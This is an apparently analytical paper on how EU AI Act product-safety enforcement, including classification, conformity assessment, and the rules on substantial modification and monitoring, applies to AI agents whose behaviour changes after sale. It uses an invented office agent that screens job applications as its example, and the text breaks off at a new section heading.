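# Market surveillance of AI agents in the EU: can product-safety enforcement police systems that change behaviour after sale?

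## The EU product-safety model and the agents it now covers

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence mainly as a matter of product safety, using the same kind of rules that cover toys, lifts and medical devices. The main law is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which has been in force since 1 August 2024. Companies that sell riskier AI systems must check them against legal requirements before sale and monitor them afterwards. Public bodies called market surveillance authorities can intervene when a system already on the market proves unsafe or unlawful.

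An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as email, databases or a web browser. Companies buy and sell agents like other products, but much of an agent's behaviour takes shape only after purchase, through the buyer's instructions, later updates and the agent's own stored notes. It is unclear how well authorities can police such systems with methods developed for physical goods.

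### From legal requirement to inspection

EU lawyers call the common template for product rules the New Legislative Framework. It dates from 2008, but the idea behind it goes back to 1985, when the member states gave up trying to agree on detailed technical specifications for every product and instead divided the work among legislators, engineers, manufacturers and inspectors.

Legislators write the essential requirements, which state what a product must achieve but not how. A toy for small children must not choke them. The European standards bodies then turn the requirement into a measurable test. Their toy standard describes a small cylinder, and a part that fits inside it is too small for a toddler's toy. Once the European Commission has cited such a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows it is presumed to comply with the requirement. A manufacturer may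 use another method, but must then show that the product meets the requirement.

The manufacturer shows that a product meets the requirements through a conformity assessment. For many goods it does this alone, using its own tests and paperwork, but for some riskier ones an independent testing organisation, called a notified body, must take part. The manufacturer then signs a declaration, affixes the CE marking and may sell the product in every member state. Public authorities usually don't examine the product before it goes on sale. Under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, which has applied since 2021, they select products already on sale, test them or review their paperwork, and make the companies responsible correct or remove any that break the rules.

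The AI Act follows the same order for high-risk AI systems, which form part of certain regulated products or serve a sensitive use on the Act's list, such as recruitment. Articles 8 to 15 set out the essential requirements, which cover matters like risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. The Act also uses the same terms. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current Act, defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils those requirements, and the CE marking as the provider's indication that it does. The provider, who takes the manufacturer's place, is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name.

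### What the sequence presupposes

All this works well for a kettle, because a kettle has some properties that product lawyers rarely need to spell out.

A test before sale can show that a kitchen appliance will be safe for years only if its design does not change after the sale. EU legislators relied on this idea as recently as July 2026, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which contains a grace period for high-risk AI systems already on the market. If a company has lawfully sold at least one "individual unit" before the cut-off date, it may keep selling units of the same "type and model" without new certification, as long as the design stays the same.

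The wording of that rule also suggests a second property, that copies of a product are identifiable and alike. An inspector who tests three kettles learns something about the other 50,000, and the manufacturer can use batch numbers to identify which ones to recall.

Finally, the authority can find the maker. The maker's name is on the box, and a maker outside the EU has an importer or a representative inside it. The maker also controls the design, so an order to the maker can lead to a repair.

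*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for companies that build agents, reports that legal scholars have already found these assumptions, which it summarises as "discrete technical artifacts, static risk profiles, fixed actor roles", under strain. The strain comes from systems that adapt, delegate and act across chains of tools. Some other regulated products also change after sale, since cars and medical devices receive software updates. The AI Act allows for such change by defining an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". It also widens the notion of a recall to include switching a system off where it is, as well as returning it to the provider. The Act therefore adapts the product-safety model to AI, but it keeps the order of events, with the main check at the start.

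### How an AI system becomes a product for the inspector

A program running on a rented server is not obviously a "product" under a regulation about goods. Article 74(1) of the AI Act deals with this by requiring authorities to read "product" in Regulation 2019/1020 as including every AI system within the Act's scope, and "economic operator" as including all the operators named in Article 2(1) of the Act.

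The second substitution extends market surveillance to users of AI systems. In ordinary product law, the economic operators are roughly the businesses that make, import and distribute the goods. The AI Act's list also includes the deployer, meaning anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Inspectors have little to do with a business that misuses an ordinary product, but they may well contact a company that misdirects its AI system.

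The first substitution, in Article 74(1), covers all AI systems in scope, whereas conformity assessment and the CE marking exist only for high-risk systems. An agent that never needed a CE marking therefore still counts as a product that an authority may examine, though only against the duties that apply to it.

*How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on the European Commission's help desk for the Act, says that an agent typically counts as an AI system. The term "agent" has no legal definition, and agents are not a separate category. An agent will usually contain at least one general-purpose AI model, meaning a model able to do many different tasks, and will usually have some form of interface. Together these make it an AI system, so the rules for systems and the rules for models both apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". Nannini and colleagues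 reach the same conclusion by going through the legal definition of an AI system clause by clause, and it is hard to see a good argument against them. Regulation 2026/1744 has meanwhile added the words "Agentic AI" to an annex of the Act, but only within a code describing which technologies a notified body is competent to assess. This addition creates no duties specific to agents.

### The parts of an agent

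For the purposes of market surveillance it helps to take an agent apart into a model, instructions, tools and memory.

The model is the trained network that reads and produces text. The instructions tell it what to do. The provider writes standing rules for every customer, and the deployer sets the task. The tools are functions in other software, such as one that sends an email or one that changes a record in a personnel database. The memory is whatever the agent stores from earlier work and reads later.

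These parts work in a loop. Software around the model sends it the instructions, a description of the available tools and any relevant notes from memory. The model replies with a step, often a request to use a tool. The software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step, until the task is done. Nannini and colleagues regard calling external tools as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own, because it lets the agent change things in the world by sending messages, writing files or executing transactions. They also stress that people need not approve each intermediate step.

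This has two legal consequences. First, the model's output depends on everything in the loop, so a new sentence in the instructions or a new note in memory can change what the agent does without any change to the model. Second, when an agent runs on another company's model, the Act regulates the model and the system separately. The model supplier is responsible for the model under one chapter, and the agent's provider is responsible for the system under another.

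### An invented example: the office agent

The following case is invented, though nothing in it is exotic.

A software vendor sells a general office agent to businesses across the EU. The agent has 20 tools, including email, a calendar, file storage, a web browser and access to the customer's personnel database. It runs on a model that the vendor rents from another company, the model supplier. In its sales material, the vendor describes the agent as an assistant for everyday office work and does not mention hiring.

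A retailer buys the agent, and a manager tells it to clear the personnel department's backlog of job applications without saying how. The agent opens the applications, compares them with the job descriptions, ranks the candidates and sends rejections to those at the bottom. Some months later the model supplier replaces the model with a newer one. Throughout, the agent adds notes to its memory on which candidates the managers invited, and uses them in the next round.

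Each piece of this is familiar to regulators. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. Nannini and colleagues include an agent that screens applications, ranks candidates and drafts rejection emails among their common types, and label it high-risk. In November 2026, *KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung*, on the German law blog Digitalisierung & Recht, discussed almost the same situation, in which a company uses a general-purpose agent to sift job applications, and called it the real trap in the Act. The office agent is difficult because the vendor did not sell a recruitment tool and the retailer did not set out to buy one.

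### Four ways an agent changes after sale

The first and most common source of change is the deployer's instructions. The manager's one sentence turned an office assistant into a recruitment system, although the vendor changed nothing and released no new version. Another customer may be using the same version to book meeting rooms. The analogy with identical copies is weakest here, because an inspector who tests the vendor's demonstration account learns little about what the retailer's agent does to applicants.

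The provider's own updates are the kind of change most familiar in product law. The provider might add another tool, reword the agent's standing instructions or allow it to send emails without confirmation. It decides on the change, can test it beforehand and can keep a record of versions. The main difference from physical goods is that the provider can change the agent for every customer overnight.

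It is more troublesome when the supplier replaces the model. The vendor tested its agent with the old model. The new one may be better on average but respond differently to the same instructions, for example by rejecting more applicants when told to "clear the backlog". The change affects every customer's agent at once, and the vendor whose name is on the product did not make it. The supplier that did make it sells a component and may know nothing about the retailer's recruitment. The vendor may have been notified of the switch, or may have set its agent to use the newest version automatically. The retailer may never learn of it.

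The last source of change is accumulated memory or learning, which can alter an agent's behaviour without anyone deciding to change it. The agent's notes on past invitations begin to influence its rankings, so if the managers favoured applicants from certain schools, the agent may come to do so too. In some systems the model's internal parameters also keep adjusting to new data, but stored notes are enough to produce the effect. This shift, which no one released as an update, is called behavioural drift. Two office agents that were identical on the day of sale can come to behave differently because they worked for different customers.

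These sources of change can also combine. If the retailer's agent starts rejecting more candidates in the spring, the cause may be a new instruction, the new model, the old notes or the way the new model reads the old notes. An authority faces a practical difficulty even before it asks which of these changes the law treats as creating a new product that needs a new assessment. In three of the four cases, the company that would have assessed the agent is not the one that changed it.

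### What applies in December 2026

Much of the system described so far is not yet in operation. The AI Act takes effect in stages, and Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the most important stage. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the amendments.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy duties, the original list of prohibited practices |
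| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models; deadline for member states to designate authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; start of enforcement for models, prohibitions, transparency and AI literacy |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; end of the transition period for marking AI-generated content from older systems |
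| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, recruitment among them |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under the EU legislation listed in Annex I |

The postponement is 16 months for the listed uses and a year for AI in regulated products, measured from the original dates in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. According to the recitals of Regulation 2026/1744, the legislators postponed the dates because the harmonised standards, the arrangements for conformity assessment and the national authorities were late. These are the second, third and last steps in the sequence, and without them companies would have had little help in meeting the essential requirements.

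Few of the rules that already apply affect the office agent. The model supplier has duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. The prohibitions apply to everybody, but they do not cover ranking job applicants. If the agent deals directly with candidates, the transparency rules require that they can tell they are dealing with an AI. According to Digitalisierung & Recht, under the Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2026, an agent that acts autonomously for someone should also disclose on whose behalf it acts. The requirements specific to high-risk systems, including risk management, logging and human oversight of the rejections, do not apply until 2 December 2027.

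The grace period may stretch this further. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, written before the amendment passed, complained that systems sold before the new dates need not comply at all unless someone modifies them significantly. The final text confirms this, since under the amended Article 111(2) operators of older high-risk systems come under the Act only if the design changes significantly after the cut-off. Systems intended for public authorities are the exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. Such a rule gradually stops mattering for goods with a fixed design, as new models replace old ones, but its effect on agents will depend heavily on what counts as "design".

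### Whether the monitoring and incident duties already have effect

Two duties in the Act matter especially for systems that change after sale. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use (post-market monitoring). Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health or breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. The published guidance is contradictory on whether these duties already bind anyone in December 2026.

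On a literal reading, Articles 72 and 73 apply from 2 August 2026. The only relevant parts of the Act that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed are Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so the Act's general start date governs them. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a widely used online copy of the Act, gives the same date. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation, also records both duties as applicable since August 2026 to AI in products under Section A of Annex I. This has some support in the text, because the original Act delayed the classification rule for such products together with "the corresponding obligations in this Regulation", wherever those appeared, and the new wording drops that phrase.

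According to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, incident reporting starts on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The text of the law in effect supports the Latvian dates. Both duties fall on providers of high-risk AI systems, and Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk. Article 6 is in Section 1 of Chapter III, which the legislators did postpone. According to a 2025 paper on the proposal, from the document register of the Council of the European Union, no system counts as high-risk while Article 6 does not apply, so duties elsewhere in the Act may apply but "do not yet have practical effect". The paper's example is Article 86, on the right to an explanation of individual decisions. The same logic applies to Articles 72 and 73, though this is an inference.

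Article 111(2) independently supports this. Any high-risk system on the market today entered it before the cut-off date. Apart from the prohibitions, the Act applies to operators of such systems only if the design changes significantly "as from that date", which cannot happen in 2026. The practical provisions are also consistent with this. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, which is also a postponed requirement, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan.

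Articles 72 and 73 are therefore already law but probably have no effect on high-risk systems before 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type. The Court of Justice could disagree, so a cautious maker of medical devices might choose to comply earlier. On this reading, if the office agent rejects applicants unfairly this winter, neither the vendor nor the retailer has a duty under these two articles to look for the problem or report it. A rejected candidate could still complain to an authority, since the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains that anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement may do so. But the candidate would have to point to a rule that already applies, and the AI Act does not yet have one for the ranking itself.

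## Classifying and assessing an agent before sale

The AI Act's high-risk rules for recruitment start on 2 December 2027. They will help a rejected job applicant only if the agent that ranked the applications counts as a high-risk system. The agent's provider decides this itself, before selling the first copy. If the agent is high-risk, the provider must assess it against the Act's requirements and sign a declaration of the result. Otherwise those requirements do not apply, and an inspector who later examines the agent has little to check it against.

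The most detailed guide to the decision is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, which runs to more than 150 pages and includes many examples. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, and both the compliance company Secure Privacy and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded report that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have done so by early December. Secure Privacy expects market surveillance authorities to start from the Commission's interpretation anyway, so a provider who departs from it will need to document its reasons.

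### Two routes into the high-risk category

Article 6(1) covers AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the EU product laws in Annex I, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. It applies only if the product law also requires an independent conformity assessment. Regulation 2026/1744 clarified the term "safety component" in July. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Features that only assist the user, add convenience or improve performance do not fulfil a safety function.

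The European Commission uses household heating to illustrate which AI systems are safety components. A system that tunes combustion in a gas appliance to save energy is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. A system that learns a family's habits and sets the heating schedule is not, because a malfunction could at worst leave people cold or with a larger bill. Malfunctions include drift in performance, and software delivered as an update or a remote service can also be a safety component. An agent that controls the timing of a lift's doors could therefore be classified as high-risk by this route. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the independent assessment if it follows harmonised standards, but the AI system is still high-risk.

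None of this applies to the office agent, which works with emails and files and is not part of any product in Annex I. It can become high-risk only under Article 6(2), through Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list is exhaustive, so an AI system is not high-risk merely because it operates in a personnel department.

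In employment, the listed high-risk uses are recruiting or selecting people and managing them once they have the job. The European Commission reads both broadly. Evaluating candidates includes any scoring, ranking or judgement of their suitability, and a system is covered if it appreciably influences the decision, even if a person makes it. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status, so it cannot exempt a system from that status. A ranking tool therefore stays high-risk even if recruiters may overrule it.

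### How intended purpose decides the result

Annex III applies to systems "intended to be used" for a listed purpose. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends for the system, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material, other statements and technical documentation. An inspector therefore classifies an agent largely from what the provider has written about it.

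This works well for software with one job, because a company that sells a CV-ranking program can hardly avoid describing it as one. But a company that sells a general agent can advertise help with any task and leave the details to its customers. If only advertised uses counted, vague advertising would be the easiest way to avoid the Act.

The European Commission tries to close this gap in paragraph 12 of the draft. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful, and its materials neither rule out high-risk uses nor restrict the system in a consistent way, the Commission treats those uses as part of what the system is intended for, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding these uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them. The provider has to describe the limits clearly,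 concretely and consistently in all its materials.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as in effect presuming that broadly marketed multi-purpose systems are high-risk unless the provider has taken coherent steps to exclude high-risk uses. It warns that this may be hard to do, since many providers of general-purpose AI mention personnel work, recruitment or public-sector decisions in their marketing.

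There is a decent legal argument against paragraph 12. The definition of intended purpose refers to the use that the provider specifies, and a provider who doesn't mention recruitment hasn't specified that use. The Act has a separate term, reasonably foreseeable misuse, for uses outside the intended purpose, and the Commission itself stresses the distinction two paragraphs earlier. Article 25 also makes a company responsible as a provider if it gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose. Legislators would have had less need for that rule if most general-purpose systems were already high-risk.

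However, the definition expressly includes promotional statements, and a promise to handle any office task covers sorting applications. The Commission's reading is therefore convincing where a vendor promises that, but less so where the vendor describes ordinary functions and never mentions hiring. The draft does not classify systems by capability alone. In a footnote, the Commission accepts that a tool for comparing tenders does not become a recruitment system just because it could, in theory, evaluate an offer from a self-employed person.

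### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) may still exempt a system that falls under Annex III from the high-risk rules if it meets any of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in earlier human decisions, or prepares for an assessment. In each case the system should not materially influence the outcome of the decision, and the European Commission wants all four conditions read narrowly.

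The provider judges for itself whether its system qualifies. It must write down its reasons before sale and register the system in an EU database, a duty that Regulation 2026/1744 simplified but kept. An authority can ask for the reasons later and overturn the classification.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Ranking job applicants is profiling in this sense. The Commission's employment examples cover much of what an office agent might do for a personnel department, and they show how similar the exempt and high-risk tasks are.

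| Sole purpose of the AI system | Result under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Proposing interview times and sending reminders | Exempt |
| Acknowledging receipt of applications | Exempt |
| Organising CV information in a searchable database | Exempt |
| Checking a professional licence against an official register | Exempt |
| Scoring, ranking or shortlisting candidates | High-risk |
| Background checks that label applicants by risk | High-risk |
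| Assigning tasks by workers' availability | Outside Annex III |
| Assigning tasks by workers' punctuality or responsiveness | High-risk |

The last two rows are hard to apply to an agent with memory. An agent that assigns tasks by availability may also keep notes on who answers quickly, and may start using them to assign tasks. It would then be doing high-risk work without having been given a new tool or instruction. But the provider has to classify the agent before any of this happens, based on its intended use.

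### Linked and agentic systems

The European Commission treats several AI systems as a single system where they have a combined purpose, or joint outputs, that materially influence a decision about an individual. A provider therefore cannot avoid the high-risk category by having one component extract facts from the CVs, another compare them with the job description and a third draft the emails, even if each is too limited to count as a recruitment system on its own. The Commission applies the same rule to agentic systems "that coordinate and interact through linked actions", provided the actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. A procedural function remains exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the assessment of the individual case.

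This makes sense for the office agent, because assessing its email function without the ranking that determines who gets which email would be artificial.

However, paragraph 90 of the draft, which covers the exemption, carelessly omits the proviso in paragraph 75 about an intended high-risk purpose. It also cross-refers to a paragraph on an unrelated subject. Read literally, paragraph 90 denies the exemption to any system that forms part of an agentic system, so an agent that only schedules interviews might be high-risk. The Commission probably intends the proviso to apply, since it lists interview scheduling as exempt without making an exception for agents. Providers of simple agents have good reason to want the proviso repeated in the final text.

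### The office agent on two versions of its sales material

Suppose the vendor first sells the office agent in January 2028, so that the grace period for older systems does not apply.

In one version of the sales material, the vendor calls the agent an assistant for everyday office work. The brochure lists the agent's 20 tools, including access to the personnel database, but does not mention hiring. The contract and the documentation do not exclude hiring. Under paragraph 12 this agent is high-risk, because the vendor presents it as suitable for office work in general, and an agent that can read documents, open personnel records and send email can obviously sort job applications. The exemption does not apply, because ranking applicants is profiling. The vendor could still argue in court that it never specified recruitment as a use. The argument has some chance of succeeding, but few companies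 would want to rely on it when launching a product.

In the other version, the vendor describes the agent as a tool for scheduling, correspondence and finding files. The instructions, contract, usage policy, website and technical documentation all state that customers must not use it to screen, rank or evaluate job applicants or staff. They also exclude the other uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring. The demonstrations show the agent booking travel and meeting rooms. This agent is not high-risk, although its code is the same. It would be high-risk if the exclusion appeared only in the terms of service and a video on the website showed the agent screening CVs.

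The draft does not oblige the vendor to block the excluded uses technically. A careful vendor might do so anyway, for instance by leaving the personnel database out of the standard tools, because including it would be hard to reconcile with the claim that the agent is not for personnel work. But the draft appears to require only that the vendor's wording be consistent. The retailer's manager can then type the same sentence about the backlog, and the agent will rank the same applicants, though no one has assessed it for that task. The retailer may take on the provider's duties by changing the agent's purpose, but this happens only after the sale, and the retailer may not notice.

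### What the provider must assess

In the first version, the vendor must show that the agent meets Articles 9 to 15 before putting it on the market. According to the recitals of Regulation 2026/1744, these requirements address risks specific to AI, including bias, poor robustness and "unpredictable model behaviour". The right-hand column below shows how they apply to the office agent.

| Article | Requirement | What it could mean for the office agent |
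|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management over the system's whole life, including foreseeable misuse, with tests before sale | Identify how the agent could treat applicants wrongly, reduce those risks and test the result |
| 10 | Suitable, representative data and checks for bias | Test on applications from a realistic range of candidates |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Describe the model, standing instructions, tools and memory |
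| 12 | Automatic logs | Record tool calls and their results |
| 13 | Instructions that let deployers understand the system | Tell the retailer how accurate the ranking is and where it fails |
| 14 | Effective human oversight | Let a manager review, override and stop the agent |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Resist malicious text in a CV, and keep old notes from reinforcing a bias |

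Several of these are harder for a vendor that rents its model. It did not choose the training data and usually can't inspect them, so it has to rely on the model supplier's documentation and its own tests. Article 15 addresses one agent problem quite directly by requiring providers of systems that keep learning after sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. It is debatable whether an agent that only stores notes "learns" in this sense.

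### Self-assessment and notified bodies

The Act has two assessment procedures of its own. Under Annex VI, the provider carries out the whole assessment itself. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines the technical documentation to see whether the AI system complies with Articles 9 to 15, and checks that the design process and post-market monitoring plan match the documentation.

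Under Annex VII, a notified body audits the quality management system and examines the technical documentation. It can ask for more evidence, demand further tests or run its own, and in some circumstances obtain access to the model. If satisfied, it issues a certificate, which lasts at most four years for Annex III systems, and then carries out periodic audits.

Only Annex VI applies to an agent that handles job applications. Among the uses in Annex III, a notified body has a role only for biometric systems, and even there a provider that has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards may choose to assess itself. Accordingly, the list of competences for notified bodies in Regulation 2026/1744 has codes for biometric systems but for no other area of Annex III. AI systems in Annex I products instead follow the procedure in the relevant product law, as do systems that fall under both annexes.

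So nobody outside the vendor's company has to assess the office agent before it starts rejecting people. The legislators explained in the Act's recitals that they wanted to limit independent assessment, at least initially, because the existing certifiers came from product safety and the risks of AI are different. That is reasonable, and a certificate for a fast-changing agent might well be out of date within months. But without independent assessment, later inspection matters more, because the inspector's file will contain only the vendor's own judgement.

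### The state of the standards

A provider that assesses its own agent needs criteria to assess it against. Article 14 requires effective oversight and Article 15 an appropriate level of accuracy, but neither sets a numerical threshold. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the detail, though the European Commission notes in its request to the standards bodies that the presumption of compliance extends only to the requirements a given standard covers.

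*AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), from the European Parliament's research service, traces the delays. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025.

The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations in any sector that provide AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert records that the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October. In late October, the Parliament's researchers described the other standards as still under development.

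EN 18286 helps the vendor with the first step of Annex VI, but it covers how a company organises its work, and a well-run company can still sell an agent that ranks people badly. There is no harmonised standard yet for the agent itself, such as how accurate its rankings must be or what its logs must contain. The vendor can still assess its own agent, because the Act allows self-assessment for recruitment with or without standards. Without such a standard, two vendors could choose very different thresholds and both declare that their agents comply.

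### What an assessment can fix

Some properties of an agent are as stable as the thickness of a kettle's insulation, because they belong to the ordinary software around the model and do not depend on what the model proposes.

The tool list is the simplest. If the software offers the agent no function for changing personnel records, the agent cannot use one, however a manager words the task. Permissions similarly limit what the agent can do within each tool. The vendor can make the database read-only, or allow email to colleagues but not to applicants. An assessor can check the tool list and permissions by reading the configuration and trying a few forbidden calls.

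The vendor can also build in oversight points, where the software stops and waits for a person. For example, it might hold every rejection until a manager approves it. The assessment can confirm that the agent waits for approval, but not that the manager will read each case before giving it. A manager who has to approve 400 rejections in a morning will probably click through most of them. Article 14 mentions this tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and requires the provider to enable the people overseeing the system to remain aware of it.

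Logging can be equally firm. The software can record every tool call and its result, along with the instructions, the notes the agent read and the model version. The log doesn't prevent anything, but without it nobody could later work out why the agent rejected more candidates in the spring.

All four measures need to stay in place after the sale. If the retailer can add tools or switch off the approval step in a settings menu, the assessment has to cover those settings too, or the vendor has to lock them. The Act also lets a provider plan certain changes in advance and include them in the original assessment.

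### What testing before sale cannot settle

Within these limits the agent decides what to do next, and the number of possible paths grows very quickly. The office agent can call any of its 20 tools at each step, so a task that takes ten calls can unfold in 20<sup>10</sup>, or about ten trillion, different ways. Testing each sequence once, at one test per second, would take more than 300,000 years.

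The figure is crude because most of those sequences make no sense and no competent agent would produce them. But the count also ignores the content of each call, and the same email tool can send an invitation or a rejection. The figure still shows why a short tool list matters. An agent with five tools instead of 20 has just under ten million possible ten-call sequences, about a million times fewer.

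No manufacturer tests every possible situation. Testers instead take a sample and estimate how often the product fails. Article 9 allows for this by requiring tests against "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The value of this testing therefore depends on how much a good result proves.

If the vendor runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no failures, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the agent's true failure rate is below about 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. An agent with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup> chance of passing every test, and that chance drops below 5% when *p* exceeds about 0.001. Statisticians use the rule of three to approximate this upper limit as 3/*n* after *n* tests without a failure.

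An agent with a perfect score could thus still fail about 0.1% of the time, or about 1,000 times per million tasks. That rate would be excellent for booking meeting rooms, but for sending rejection letters it could mean that 1,000 people lost a chance at a job because of a software error. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the vendor would need about three million tests without a failure.

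Even this limit holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand variations on 30 basic scenarios are not 3,000 independent tests, because an agent that handles one variation will usually handle others on the same scenario. Making the tests resemble real use is the bigger problem for a general agent. If the vendor drew its 3,000 tests from typical office work and only 30 involved job applications, the limit for that kind of task is about 10%, and the other 2,970 clean results don't lower it. The vendor could test recruitment much more heavily, but it cannot know how each customer will word the task, what the applications will look like or what the agent's memory will contain by then.

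Tests that look at one task at a time also tend to miss unfair rankings. Each rejection may seem defensible, and only a comparison across hundreds of applicants would show that the agent favours certain schools. The vendor can make such comparisons before sale using invented CVs that are identical except for one detail. However, this covers only the biases the vendor thought to look for and the version of the model it was renting at the time.

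## When a change after sale makes a new product

When the model supplier replaces the model inside the office agent, the vendor's test results no longer describe the agent in use. The vendor must then carry out a new conformity assessment only if the change is a substantial modification, a concept that EU product law already used for machinery and other goods. Such a change legally creates a new AI system. After any other change, the original assessment remains valid, even if the agent now behaves quite differently.

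### The definition

The definition in Article 3(23) has three parts, and Regulation 2026/1744 did not change it, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act. First, the change must occur after the provider has placed the AI system on the market or put it into service. Second, the provider must not have "foreseen or planned" the change in the initial conformity assessment. Third, the change must either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modify the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

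This wording does not specify who has to make the change. The vendor, the model supplier and the retailer can all change the office agent, and the agent can arguably change itself by accumulating notes. The Act exempts certain changes in systems that keep learning after sale, which suggests that a change can count even if no person made it, since the exemption would otherwise be unnecessary.

The line between using a system and changing it is less clear. A manager who types a task is using the agent, much as a driver who turns left is using a car. But the manager might save the same sentence as a standing instruction, which the software then sends to the model with every task. This seems to be a change, because the agent's configuration now differs from the one the vendor assessed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, lists changes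 that can affect compliance, including new tools, new data sources and standing instructions that unlock new capabilities.

The words "foreseen or planned" need a strict reading. A vendor that rents its model can easily foresee that the supplier will release a new one next year. If that were enough, replacing the model would never make a new product. Recital 128 sets a higher standard for systems that keep learning, requiring the provider to have determined the changes in advance and assessed them in the conformity assessment. It makes sense to apply the same standard to other changes.

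The phrase about affecting compliance is ambiguous. It could cover only changes that make a system break a requirement. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) read it roughly this way in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It could also cover changes in how well a system meets a requirement. Schnurr takes this view, giving the example of retraining that affects accuracy for different groups. Recital 128 goes further and includes any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture.

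A recital cannot extend an article, but it can help settle an ambiguity. The wider reading also makes more sense here, because reassessment is most useful when a change leaves compliance uncertain. If a change makes the agent break the rules, the vendor has to repair it, and a new assessment would only confirm the failure.

"Modifying the intended purpose" must also cover putting a system to a new use. Article 3(12) ties the intended purpose to the provider's own materials, so on a literal reading a customer could never modify it, yet Article 25 deals with customers who do. Schnurr thinks a shift from one use listed in Annex III to another will normally be substantial. He finds it harder to judge an expansion within one listed use, such as from ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs to ranking them for every job in the company.

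The European Commission has not settled any of this. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 deal only with classification. According to Schnurr, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models and some AI systems, was still working in June on guidelines for substantial modification.

### A new assessment, unless the provider planned the change

Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system that has undergone a conformity assessment must undergo a new one after a substantial modification, even if it stays with the customer who already has it. However, Schnurr notes that the Blue Guide, the European Commission's general handbook on EU product rules, does not require a manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves unaffected. The office agent's vendor would again carry out the assessment itself under Annex VI, so it would decide whether the change is substantial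 and, if so, whether the changed agent passes.

Article 43(4) also provides that changes to a system that continues to learn, or to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. For other planned changes, such as a scheduled model replacement, the provider can rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in the definition of substantial modification.

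The vendor might, for example, include a plan for model replacements in its original assessment. Under the plan, the vendor would install a new model only after the agent had passed all the original tests again. When the vendor submits pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex, the agent's shortlisting rates for men and women must stay within two percentage points of each other. A manager must still approve every rejection. A replacement that meets these conditions would be a planned change.

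Such a plan sets the procedure and the limits, but it doesn't predict how the next model will behave. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for calculating in advance how far a given amount of further training can change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. If courts required providers to assess the actual change in advance, the exemption would be almost useless for modern AI. Accepting a plan with firm limits and a test before each release seems the only workable alternative.

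### The Blue Guide and the Cyber Resilience Act

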